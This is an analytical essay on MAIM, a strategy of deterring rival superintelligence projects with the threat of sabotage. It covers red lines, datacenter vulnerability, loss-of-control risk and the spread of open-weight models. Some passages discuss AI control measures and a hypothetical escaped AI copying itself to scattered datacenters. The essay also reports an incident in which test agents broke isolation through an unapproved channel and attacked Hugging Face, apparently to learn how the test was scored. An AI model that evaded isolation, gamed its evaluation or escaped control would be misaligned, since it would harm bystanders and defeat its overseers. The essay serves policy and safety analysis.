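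But the two losses are equal only if a state that backs down gives up its whole AI program. If the threat covers only a recursion and spares datacenters that only run consumer services, as the original paper proposes, a government that complies can keep its chips, researchers and commercial AI, while a sabotaged project might lose much of its hardware. The objection is therefore weak against a narrow red line and much stronger against one that forbids advanced AI in general.

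Hendrycks and Khoja's reply relies partly on the cost of protection, which a racing state has to pay even if nobody attacks. Suppose protection costs 15. Success is then worth 85 and a sabotaged project is worth minus 25, so the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter racing falls from 73 percent to about 59 percent. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If it cut that chance from 75 percent to 50 percent, a government that had been deterred would find racing worthwhile. The cost therefore helps deter racing only while protection is expensive and not very effective.

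The further penalty in the table represents the harsher measures that Hendrycks and Khoja expect a defiant state to face. They do not believe a government that foresaw these consequences would pursue dominance no matter what. They are probably right about most governments, but their claim is less convincing for leaders who expect to lose everything if they come second.

Sabotage might still prevent a monopoly without deterring anyone, because a monopoly depends on being well ahead. If one country leads by six months and sabotage delays it by six months, its lead is gone even if its project survives, provided the saboteur keeps making progress in the meantime. The saboteur may also have to attack again. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block any sabotage. Sabotage therefore has to come early, so the timing of the recursion red line matters.

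### Whether a lead of months is decisive

Wildeford and Delaney base their doubts about a decisive lead partly on the years from 2022 to 2025, when AI advanced at a manageable pace and China stayed only about six months behind the United States. They also think that if China tried to steal a model it could not build itself, it very likely could, since an AI model is a set of files.

A reader's comment beneath Wildeford's essay replies that the size of the capability gap matters, however many months it spans. Neither country would have much reason to sabotage the other if everyone could be confident that the gap would stay small, but the prospect of a recursion undermines that confidence. Delaney's later review also treats the capability gap as what matters. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI research would speed up once AI systems did all of it.

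Hendrycks and Khoja rely here on what AI companies expect. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state cannot base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong. The quotations are poor evidence that a recursion would work, since both men lead companies that gain when people believe it would, but they are better evidence of what a worried government would hear.

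The comment also treats theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap. In the racing example, if a stolen copy turned a monopoly worth 100 into a shared lead worth 30, a 25 percent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to make racing a bad bet. Delaney cautions that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with the same model.

Mazarr, writing in early 2026, goes further than Wildeford and Delaney. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no country would have a single moment when it could impose its will on the rest. In his view, even a brilliant AI could not make biology or strategic decisions simple. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things, which means many advantages would take years to matter.

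In July 2026, RAND published a related argument that, under plausible intermediate scenarios, a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were somewhat better at managing risks and recovering from AI-caused disruption.

These delays would give rivals time to catch up or copy the leader, making a sudden monopoly less likely. They apply less to cyberweapons, which need no factories. They also would not help a rival that kept falling further behind in the meantime. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM includes continued investment in AI so that the United States never falls decisively behind. Such investment also helps prevent a monopoly, but only for countries that can afford it.

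Sabotage deterrence depends as much on what rivals believe as on whether they are right. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the expectation of "an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage." The same expectation gives a rival its motive for sabotage. A government that did not share it would have little reason to attack, and so would do little to check a country about to gain such an advantage.

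China's government may be in that position. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that experts there don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage soon. They regard the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the skeptics are wrong, American superintelligence could take China by surprise.

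Delaney still thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. He multiplies this by the 60 percent chance of effective sabotage and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war, which gives about 25 percent. These figures are one informed person's guesses, but they show how much the forecast depends on perceptions. If China were certain to see the danger, the result would be 36 percent.

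A government can also make the opposite mistake of fearing a monopoly that is not coming, which could lead it to attack prematurely.

### Datacenters as targets

A threat of denial works only if the saboteur can find its target and disable it. The paper argues that it can, first because datacenters above ground have no defense against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and enlarging the site would be prohibitively hard if the project later needed ten times as many chips. A rival could also interfere during the years of construction, and being underground would not protect the site from a disloyal employee.

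American laboratories also seem vulnerable to covert action. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes frontier AI research as exposed to espionage and sabotage, and its executive summary claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. The report makes this claim while arguing for much stronger protection, and access that allows spying may not be enough to ruin a project.

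A saboteur may not have to ruin an AI system to limit its use, however. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American system, or simply claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the system for anything military, which would make a decisive advantage harder to get. At the other extreme, he mentions a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and computers across the country and set AI back by years. This would certainly disable datacenters, but it would be so close to nuclear war that a threat to do it is hard to believe.

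Mazarr thinks there are too many targets, and says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja instead see a few fragile points, such as the supply chains for the best chips. Both may be right, because they have different tasks in mind. A few well-chosen attacks might be enough to stop one enormous training run, but keeping a whole country out of advanced AI for years would take far more.

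Spreading a project across several sites could make sabotage much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling any one site, which would easily deter the government in the racing example if the whole project were in one place. If the project has five sites and can carry on at any one that survives, the attacker has to disable all five. Its chance of doing so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, if each attack succeeds or fails independently. That is below the 73 percent needed to deter the government without a further penalty. But if the five sites have to work together, disabling one might be enough, so spreading out protects a project only if its developers also design it to survive losses.

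Researchers at RAND recommended protection of this kind in 2026. Frelinger and Mueller's April proposal would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict and keep progress from being disrupted. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of it. Their aim is stability, since a state that cannot be disarmed has less to fear from a surprise attack. But a resilient AI sector would also be harder to stop if its government later made a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the vulnerability of current datacenters, which governments can reduce if they are willing to pay.

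The vulnerability also has to be mutual. If only one country could protect its projects, the threat of sabotage would help it hold back everyone else and gain a monopoly. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, describes it as partly a way "to maintain strategic advantage" and urges the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether American projects were supposed to remain vulnerable too. The comment beneath Wildeford's essay says more clearly that states should work to preserve mutual vulnerability even as technology changes, and might agree to keep their computing power centralized for that purpose.

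### Monopolies outside the threat's reach

All of this concerns a state that tries to leap ahead of its rivals through a project they can identify. A country could also become dominant through ordinary economic growth. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and AI helps one grow by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. After 20 years the first is about 3.7 times as large. It could afford a far bigger army and put heavy pressure on its rival, even though nothing it did in any single year looked like a bid for dominance.

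Sabotage is poorly suited to stopping a state from gaining power through AI-driven economic growth. That growth would come from AI used in thousands of offices and factories, so there would be no single project to stop. Attacking the datacenters that run the AI would also mean attacking the consumer services that Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare. They propose to deal with shifts in economic power through competitiveness instead. The problem would be more common on the gradual path to superintelligence that Mazarr describes, because slower change makes it harder to say when a rival has gone too far.

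A leader could also use AI to seize power at home. Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to follow orders, and the possibility that they will refuse helps protect against tyranny. AI systems that did their work and obeyed one person would weaken that protection. The leader would need only systems good enough for the job and control over whom they obey, not a superintelligence or even a lead over other countries. A foreign government might dislike the result, but its survival would not be at stake, so its threat to sabotage the AI would be hard to believe.

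The leader might not hold public office. *America's Superintelligence Project* attributes the possible strategic advantage to whoever "builds and controls" superintelligence, and private companies currently build the most advanced AI in the United States. Foreign rivals would probably care a great deal if a company gave its superintelligence to the American government. They would have much less reason to care which Americans controlled it, as long as those people didn't threaten other countries.

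Sabotage threats could make this danger worse. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role in AI if China starts attacking American projects. That might improve security, but it could also put the most powerful systems under the control of fewer people, who could use secrecy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. The best protections are domestic, such as courts, legislatures and divided control over AI. Delaney suggests a rule against AI systems helping to overthrow foreign governments, which could be extended to cover their own country's government.

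Successful deterrence between the United States and China could also leave the two of them in charge of everyone else. In Delaney's hopeful scenario, they negotiate a long joint slowdown and eventually share the future. Neither has a monopoly, but together they might have the kind of power over other countries that each had feared the other would gain alone. Wildeford and Delaney also warn that MAIM could lock in the current balance of power, and many countries have little power now.

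Some of the countries left out could respond with sabotage or war. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Two leading powers would therefore have to take Russia into account. A country without Russia's missiles or hackers could not threaten either project, and would depend on whatever benefits the two powers chose to share.

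## The case for it as a check on loss of control

A superintelligence that escaped human control could endanger the state that built it, its allies, its rivals, and countries that had no AI project of their own or never knew this one existed, though only the developer would have chosen to take the risk. A monopoly on superintelligence, by contrast, would at least benefit the state that won it.

Other states therefore have a reason to interfere even if they trust the developer's intentions. A promise to use the AI peacefully would not protect them if the developer lost control of it.

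### Why recursion is the step to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues think that with today's safeguards, losing control of a full-speed recursion is "highly likely and the default." They give reasons but no probability. To control a recursion, developers first have to control the AI systems that start it, and safeguards for current systems are only moderately dependable. Developers also cannot practice on the later stages, because testing an advanced recursion at full scale means running one. Engineers usually make things safe by letting prototypes fail and then fixing them, but a single failure here might leave nobody able to fix anything.

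Small errors can also build up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation of AI has a 98 percent chance of designing successors that stay under human control. The chance that control holds through 30 generations is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. A project would do better if it noticed its mistakes in time and was still able to go back to an earlier generation.

Hendrycks and colleagues would layer several protections. Developers would train the AI to defer to people and limit its hacking skills. They would also cut the datacenter off from outside networks, monitor the AI for signs of deception and have people review its work. All of this takes computing power or time away from the recursion. Human review is a particular handicap in a race because it limits the machines to human speed, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to cut it.

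States that threaten to sabotage recursion would be forbidding the step at which people drop out of AI research, while leaving most other AI alone. They could still train models, sell them and use them to help human scientists. Progress would be somewhat slower, but that is a small loss if recursion is anywhere near as dangerous as the paper claims.

### Compton's threshold

Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations suggested the risk was lower, so the test went ahead. By then Germany had surrendered, and the scientists no longer had to worry that Hitler would get a bomb first.

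*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. It compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." A 10 percent risk would be more than 33,000 times Compton's limit. If three countries each ran a recursion with an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27 percent.

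A simple model shows how fear of a rival raises the risk that a government will accept. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, losing it at minus 100, and a loss of control at minus 1,000. Let *q* be the chance that its recursion escapes control, and assume that it otherwise wins. Starting the recursion is then worth

100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* = 100 − 1,100*q*

If the government expects to lose the race by holding back, it should start whenever *q* is below about 18 percent. If deterrence also restrains the rival, so that holding back leads to a standoff worth 50, the government should start only if *q* is below about 4.5 percent. The threshold falls only because the government has a better alternative to starting.

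Even 4.5 percent is about 15,000 times Compton's limit, so removing the fear of coming second is not enough, and the prospect of sabotage has to reduce the risk further. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival finds the risk unacceptable. The most cautious government with the means to sabotage therefore sets the level of danger under MAIM, whereas in an unrestrained race the boldest government sets it, because one escaped superintelligence would endanger everyone. If Washington would accept a 15 percent risk, Beijing 5 percent and Moscow 1 percent, an American project would have to meet Moscow's 1 percent limit.

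This is the best argument for MAIM as a safety measure, and it works without a treaty or a shared estimate of the danger. But governments act on the risk they perceive, so a cautious government that underestimates *q* will let a dangerous project proceed. A reckless project can also hide its problems from foreign observers and its own superiors.

### Sabotage to enforce a halt

Others would use the threat of attack to stop much more than recursion. In a 2023 opinion article in TIME, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI systems. MIRI quotes him as saying that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium.

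Yudkowsky would use force to back a rule that states have already agreed on and that also binds the states enforcing it. MAIM starts with threats, which its proponents hope will lead to agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. They add that states will break treaties that have no threat of force behind them. Yudkowsky's plan includes such a threat, so the two positions are closer than their reputations suggest. They disagree mainly about whether AI can safely keep advancing below the red line.

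*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, comes closer to Yudkowsky on this question. Its "Threat of Sabotage" regime would keep AI capabilities low everywhere. The regime holds only if states can detect and stop a violation within the breakout time, the time a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level.

States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling datacenters and chip factories. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries reduced their fleets and destroyed existing ships, has been cited as a precedent. Disarmament would be harder if some AI systems could already automate AI research, because a country might then break out quickly with few chips. Countries might have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, and proving that nobody kept a copy would be much harder than verifying that a battleship had been scrapped.

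The paper rates the risk of losing control under this regime as medium, even with low capabilities. It rates the risk as high for an American national project and for today's light regulation, and as low only for an internationally coordinated halt. One reason for the medium rating is that the United States and China might convince each other that neither sought dominance, then rush to superintelligence anyway for economic reasons. A threat that responds only to bids for dominance would not apply to that rush, but a threat against recursion would, as long as states enforced it whatever the developer's motive.

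### Whether a recursion leaves time to respond

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, makes the main objection to using recursion as a red line. He argues that if states wait until AI systems capable of a recursion are operating, they have waited as long as they possibly could and have almost no margin for error. An AI that writes software on its own is an acceptable product, but it may be only a short step from one that could build a weapon to disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to notice the change and act before the AI took that step, and Abecassis doubts that any state could monitor AI closely enough.

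He also notes that some people expect a recursion to run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. The range of days to weeks comes from Hendrycks and Khoja's description of his view; the main text of his essay gives no figure.

The objection comes down to a comparison of times. Let *d* be the time a rival needs to detect the recursion, *r* the time it needs to decide on sabotage and carry it out, and *T* the time from the start of the recursion to disaster. If the red line lies somewhere before the recursion, let *m* be the extra warning this gives. Sabotage can arrive in time only if

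*d* + *r* < *T* + *m*

Suppose detection takes six weeks and an effective response takes four. If the recursion takes six months to become dangerous, the rival has about 16 weeks to spare. If the recursion takes three weeks, the red line must come at least seven weeks before it starts.

Hendrycks and Khoja first reply that rivals would have plenty of time, since they estimate that a takeoff would last months to years. Delaney also expects rivals to have time to notice, because AI progress has been fairly steady, although a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise them. He thinks a takeoff could be slow enough for a rival to respond but still fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage.

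These estimates fit the risk of a monopoly better than the risk of a loss of control. A state needs something close to superintelligence to dominate other great powers, but an AI might escape its developers well before that level, so *T* could be much shorter for loss of control than the projections imply. A slower takeoff would still help, because it would give the developers more time to notice problems and their rivals more time to act.

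Hendrycks and Khoja's second reply is that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, inspections and other transparency measures would let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis finds three difficulties with earlier lines. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model built for programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict well what their next model will be able to do. And a model can gain abilities after training, when developers refine it or give it new tools, so a project that passed an inspection might be quite different a few months later.

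He also thinks the argument for transparency is circular. In the original paper, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, states may not know when to make the threat. To get around this, he says, they might have to threaten things that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which he considers unprecedented and similar to blackmail.

States could avoid some of this by starting with red lines they can check from outside. Satellites can find large datacenters, for example. Abecassis favors red lines based on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also mentions a ban on training any model that reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Red lines set earlier in AI development give states more warning time but require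 them to give up more useful AI.

| Red line | What a rival has to detect | Warning time | What states give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large concentrations of AI chips | Datacenters and chip factories | Longest | Much of advanced AI, including harmless uses |
| A model with a specified dangerous skill | Test results from inside a laboratory | Uncertain, since skills can grow after training | Some useful models |
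| Fully autonomous AI research | How much people still contribute | Shortest | Speed in AI research |

Hendrycks and Khoja say a line need not be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about deliberate attacks, since a government knows when it is taking down a power grid. But a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI each month might not know when it has crossed the line.

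### Recognizing the red line in 2026

AI already does much of the work at leading laboratories, so whether a state could recognize a recursion is now partly an empirical question. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. Yet Anthropic says public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies, which a foreign government is unlikely to get without spies or an agreement.

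Anthropic has since published a figure of this kind. In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, along with other measures of the pace of development (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's own post put the share at under 1 percent in February. The rise is striking, although the company used its own models to make the ratings.

People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so it is not a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define one. Even if the index reached 100 percent, meaning that Claude led every project, it would not show whether people were checking each result or approving the work without reading it, which would be much more dangerous.

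Human checking is already under pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code took half of a team's time and became ten times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. To gain much more, the team would have to speed up review or do without it. A rival looking for the start of a recursion would therefore want to know whether people were still reviewing the work, which it couldn't learn from satellites.

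METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the best outside measurement so far in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

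METR's estimate is very uncertain despite this access. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though it was unsure of that figure too. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

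Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report. McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This suggests a problem for MAIM, because the information that would show a rival whether a laboratory was near the red line might also help the rival approach it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could one day report only a simple verdict, which would reduce this problem if both sides trusted the inspector.

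A rival also has to decide what it is measuring. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the automation of AI research from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any more human researchers or training chips. Whether this happens depends on the strength of the feedback. In simplified notation, let *a* be the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the discovery of further improvements. Let *b* be the percentage by which the same improvement raises AI capabilities, and *c* the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in capabilities speeds up discovery. Progress accelerates by itself if

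*a* + *bc* > 1

With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth becomes self-sustaining. A shortage of chips for experiments could lower *c* again, even if AI did all the research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to this point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that, to reach it, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is about 9 percent, and it appears to be growing. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with their results, because a tool can make research faster without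 setting off a process that keeps getting faster.

Full automation and runaway progress may therefore come at different times. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI but still progress slowly because it lacked chips. Another could reach self-sustaining acceleration while people still did a small but essential part of the work. Only the first would cross the red line of fully autonomous research. It would make more sense to watch for full automation, runaway progress and any reduction in human review.

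None of these measures shows that a recursion has begun, but they do show that a rival with no inside access would have very poor information about how close one was. METR worked with Anthropic for more than two months and could narrow the speedup only to a range from 1.3 to 3, so a foreign intelligence service relying on intercepted messages would probably do worse.

### Accidents that sabotage would not prevent

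In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

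The incident crossed none of MAIM's red lines, because nobody was making a bid for dominance and the agents were not designing their successors. A rival state would therefore have had no reason to threaten the project beforehand. Sabotage would not have helped much afterward either. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A foreign government could hardly have expected to identify the source sooner than OpenAI did.

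The episode bears on two of the arguments for MAIM, though it was far smaller than the catastrophe MAIM is meant to prevent, and it would be unfair to judge the proposal by whether it stops every accident at an AI company. Isolation is one of the protections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for a recursion, and it failed here with AI well short of superintelligence. Hugging Face was also a bystander, harmed by a test that someone else chose to run.

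Timing matters even more if an AI copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. Before that happens, disabling one datacenter might end the danger, but afterward the copies would keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped AI copying itself to scattered datacenters and diverting money to finance more ambitious projects. To stop it, a government would have to find every copy, possibly in countries that had no part in developing the AI, and would depend far more on those countries' cooperation than on missiles.

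An AI outside human control is also unlikely to respond to threats, so MAIM has to deter the people who decide whether to build it. It can restrain even a government that dismisses the danger, as long as that government believes its rival fears it. In the earlier example, such a government sets *q* at zero and values a successful recursion at 100. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing and the standoff is worth 50, the government will hold back when sabotage has a better than even chance of stopping the project.

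If neither government believes that people could lose control of AI, neither will threaten the other on those grounds, and each may see safety warnings as an excuse to hold it back. Delaney suggests that those who favor MAIM should try to make China more aware of the risks of racing, which would strengthen the threat against an American project. By the same reasoning, the threat would restrain a Chinese project only if American officials took the danger seriously. Fear of a monopoly could still lead each government to deter the other, but it would not help them decide which safeguards to demand.

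Sabotage also does nothing to align an AI, that is, to make it reliably act as people intend. A maiming attack may delay an unsafe system, but the next version will be just as unsafe if its developers have learned nothing in the meantime. Covert attacks could sometimes make matters worse. If developers never discovered that a saboteur had tampered with their training data, they might understand the finished system even less well than usual.

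Delaney makes the same point in his comparison of possible futures. He writes that the value of a successful slowdown is the chance of using the extra time to solve alignment, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. A five-year delay could be worth a good deal of tension if it raised the chance of solving alignment from 40 to 70 percent, but it would only postpone the danger if the chance stayed at 40 percent.

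### A slow, jointly supervised recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to ban recursion forever. They hope that ordinary AI will make countries richer and relations between the great powers calmer. A slow recursion might then go ahead in a controlled environment after extensive preparation. Several countries would supervise it, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. People would inspect the work closely, even though this would slow it down a great deal.

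States that had inspected each other's datacenters to avoid sabotage would already know how to check a joint project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several countries shut down a project together. Such a switch would be a faster and more predictable response to a dangerous recursion than a cyberattack, and it would give the bystanders who took part a say in the risk.

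Anthropic's June 2026 proposal has a similar aim but would rely on companies as well as governments. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called for an externally verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development worldwide. The company argued that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead. MAIM's supporters would add that the laboratories need a reason to keep their word, and that the threat of sabotage could provide one.

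The supervisors would still have to decide when a recursion was safe enough to begin. Compton could compare his limit with calculations based on nuclear physics, but AI has no comparable theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe much AI research as tinkering. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that current methods cannot reliably tell a misaligned AI from a safe one. It concludes that no agreement could now forbid misaligned systems while allowing AI to advance broadly. An international committee might be more patient than a government in a race, but it would have no better way to measure the risk.

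It is also unclear how long the standoff would have to last. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, and the original paper says that it should not go on for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that understanding AI well enough to proceed safely could take decades of research. If the standoff had a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. MAIM might therefore last long enough if the research is quick, but if it is slow, states will need something more durable than mutual threats long before they are ready for a joint recursion.

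What governments do during the standoff could matter as much as how long it lasts. An appendix to the original paper suggests tracking the share of computing power that goes to upgrading safeguards. A later recursion might be much safer if both sides spent the years on alignment research and inspections. If they mainly built more datacenters instead, either side could start a recursion on a larger scale, and the other would probably have less time to stop it.

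## Whether it can restrain misuse by rogue actors

Even if MAIM kept every state from starting a recursion, companies would still sell and release powerful AI models, some of which could help terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation to address terrorism. Sabotage threats might still help a little, mostly by delaying the spread of dangerous AI, but they give a terrorist group almost no reason to hold back.

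### Why the threat does not reach a terrorist group

A maiming attack on a state's superintelligence project can target its datacenters, which satellites can find, or the cooling systems and power plants it depends on. A terrorist group needs only a working copy of a model and enough hardware to run it, which leaves less to disable. Models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up to the best performance of any model within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding listed in *Open-weight models*, a page of work by the research group Epoch AI on AI that anyone can download. Running such a model can also be cheap. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals had AI models try to break into simulated company networks, and each attempt with a downloadable DeepSeek model cost about $2 to $3, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane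 de top*.

The group may also be unknown until it acts, and a government can't warn a group it has not identified. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had released sarin in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, and the police had wrongly suspected a local resident. AI may also make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would weaken any threat to punish the attackers afterward.

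Even a group that hears the warning may not weigh it as a state would. A state holds back when doing so is worth more to it than trying. A group that hates the existing order may see little value in holding back, and some of its members may welcome death. Still, Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) argues that governments can deter many terrorist groups by threatening their political goals. But threatening a group's cause, land or leaders is different from threatening to disable an AI project, so this argument supports counterterrorism rather than MAIM.

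The group can also use a model that someone else trained. Destroying the developer's datacenter would not remove copies that other people had already downloaded. A government could instead warn the developer's country not to let its companies release a model with an expert's knowledge of viruses. This threat might work before the release because it would again target a state. But Hendrycks doubts that superpowers would sabotage each other over biological weapons, and he and his co-authors propose an international agreement against such releases instead.

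### Keeping dangerous AI with rational actors

MAIM works only if destabilizing AI stays with rational actors, so nonproliferation must succeed first. If nonproliferation failed and an extremist faction gathered enough chips for a recursion, the United States and China might each restart its own project in case the other did the same.

Meeting this condition would still leave most of the danger from terrorism. A recursion would need a very large number of chips, but someone who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack needs far fewer. If governments kept every large chip cluster in responsible hands, MAIM could be stable, but terrorists could still use downloaded models.

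### Delay from a slower frontier

The most capable AI models are usually closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and control who uses them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, tend to reach the same level later. If closed models gain a dangerous skill at time *t* and open-weight models lag by *ℓ*, terrorists can download a model with that skill at about *t* + *ℓ*. If deterrence delays the closed models by *D*, terrorists can download one at about *t* + *D* + *ℓ* instead.

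Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills in particular, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* gave a range of four to seven months in July. The lag was much longer in 2024, according to an earlier Epoch report covered in Time's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*.

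| Estimate | Skills covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024, reported by Time | General | About a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ, so the table does not show a steady trend, but it suggests that governments now have months, rather than a year or more, between a skill's first appearance and its general release.

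AISI estimated the lag by identifying which older closed models each open-weight model could match. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI cautions against applying its results to other fields, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

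A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in skill. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found it well behind the American leaders at turning browser flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder. In the Vals tests, DeepSeek met 73 percent of the objectives and OpenAI's restricted model met 81 percent. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model met 27.

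Some of these gaps may not last. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at producing working attacks. The same article says Anthropic expects many other companies to build comparable models within six to 12 months.

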